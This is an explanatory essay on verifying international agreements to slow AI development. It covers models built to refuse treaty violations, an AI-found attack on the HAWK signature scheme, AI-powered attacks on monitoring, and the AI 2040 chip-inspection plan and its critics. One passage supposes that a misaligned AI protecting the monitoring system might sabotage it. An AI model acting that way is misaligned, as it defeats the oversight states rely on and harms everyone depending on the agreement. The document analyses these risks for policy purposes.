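AI systems might also help by refusing to take part in violations. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models that follow agreed principles, including a refusal to break international agreements. If AI did much of a country's research, a secret project would then have trouble using ordinary models. They think a few years of serious work could probably make 2024 models behave this way, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A state could also train a model without the restriction, so a verifier would still have to check which models were running.

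### When AI attacks the tools

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, so a key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps to break would now take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

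The attack on HAWK shows that an AI system can break a method within days even after it has passed years of review. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack gives no reason to think that the hashes in most verification proposals are weak. Defenders could also use AI to search a design for weaknesses before they install it in thousands of buildings.

The damage from a broken cryptographic method depends on what the method is used for. If someone can forge a chip's signature, another device can pass as that chip, but the parties can switch to a new method if the hardware allows updates. A broken hash function could let a company replace an old record with a false one that has the same fingerprint. The parties can prevent this by hashing the records again with a stronger function before the old function is broken. Broken encryption is worse because anyone who kept a copy of the encrypted files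 can read them, even if the parties later switch to a stronger method.

These differences suggest using cryptography mainly to protect records from tampering, and walls and guards to keep them secret. Cankaya's design already takes a similar approach, since it relies on sealed rooms and treats zero-knowledge proofs only as a possible later alternative. Verifiers could also require two unrelated signature methods, so that an attacker would have to break both. If both failed, inspectors who can still count chips by hand could fall back on that.

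Scher and Thiergart ask whether highly capable AI would defeat verification altogether. They cite a security study in which the strongest attacks are comparable to the work of about 1,000 people over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Very few organizations can mount such an attack today. If AI systems matched human experts, a state's most important operations might be comparable to the work of 100,000 expert attackers, and many more groups could do what only those few can do now. Scher and Thiergart think many of today's designs would probably fail then.

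Defenders would have AI too, and could use it to improve software and tests. Hardware is the weak point, because a flaw that an attacker finds quickly may take years to remove from millions of chips. AI might also invent a way to make advanced chips outside the monitored supply chain. If the AI protecting the monitoring system is misaligned, it might sabotage the system. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design methods now to withstand superintelligent AI. If they are right, verification has to help prevent such systems from being built too early, because it can't be expected to work once a state has one.

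### The verification plan in AI 2040

The most detailed plan for verifying a slowdown is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. It describes what they think the United States and China should do to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the scenario. The blogger isn't neutral, because he wrote small parts of the scenario and has recommended grants to organizations that build verification equipment.

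Under the plan, both governments order chip makers to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to the factories. They find existing chips by looking for large data centers and following sales records. They then move nearly all chips to licensed sites, where each country can inspect the other's and install monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

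The forecasters expect inspectors to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, which looks optimistic for China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of the country's computing power. Even if inspectors found every chip that wasn't smuggled, they would have to find about 95 percent of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5 percent overall. Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centers that inspectors could visit, but a government that wanted to cheat would start by hiding the chips missing from sales records.

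The plan accepts that each side may secretly use the chips that inspectors miss. The forecasters calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. But the project could train a powerful model much sooner. If one country hid 1.5 percent of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, it would have 330,000. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, these could match the compute used in the largest known training run in about six weeks.

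In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman rejects the claim that the system would be "trustless". The two countries would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that monitoring can detect a broken promise but can't give a state a reason to keep its promises as technology and leaders change. The objection about trust applies to any verification system, but matters more for one that depends on so much new equipment.

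Other critics worry about algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers could still discover and publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The first reader wanted to restrict publication and have American and Chinese researchers work in each other's laboratories. A third pointed out that both governments would then learn of such a method and could each run it in secret.

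Astral Codex Ten concedes that such agreements become impossible once a dangerous model needs only a university laboratory's hardware, and therefore wants the plan to achieve its aims within a few decades at most. Algorithmic progress could make a few decades too long. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, one ten-thousandth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the compute needed for the same performance falls 3-fold a year, then in a little over eight years such a cluster could match that run's performance with 90 days of training. If it falls 10-fold a year, this would take four years.
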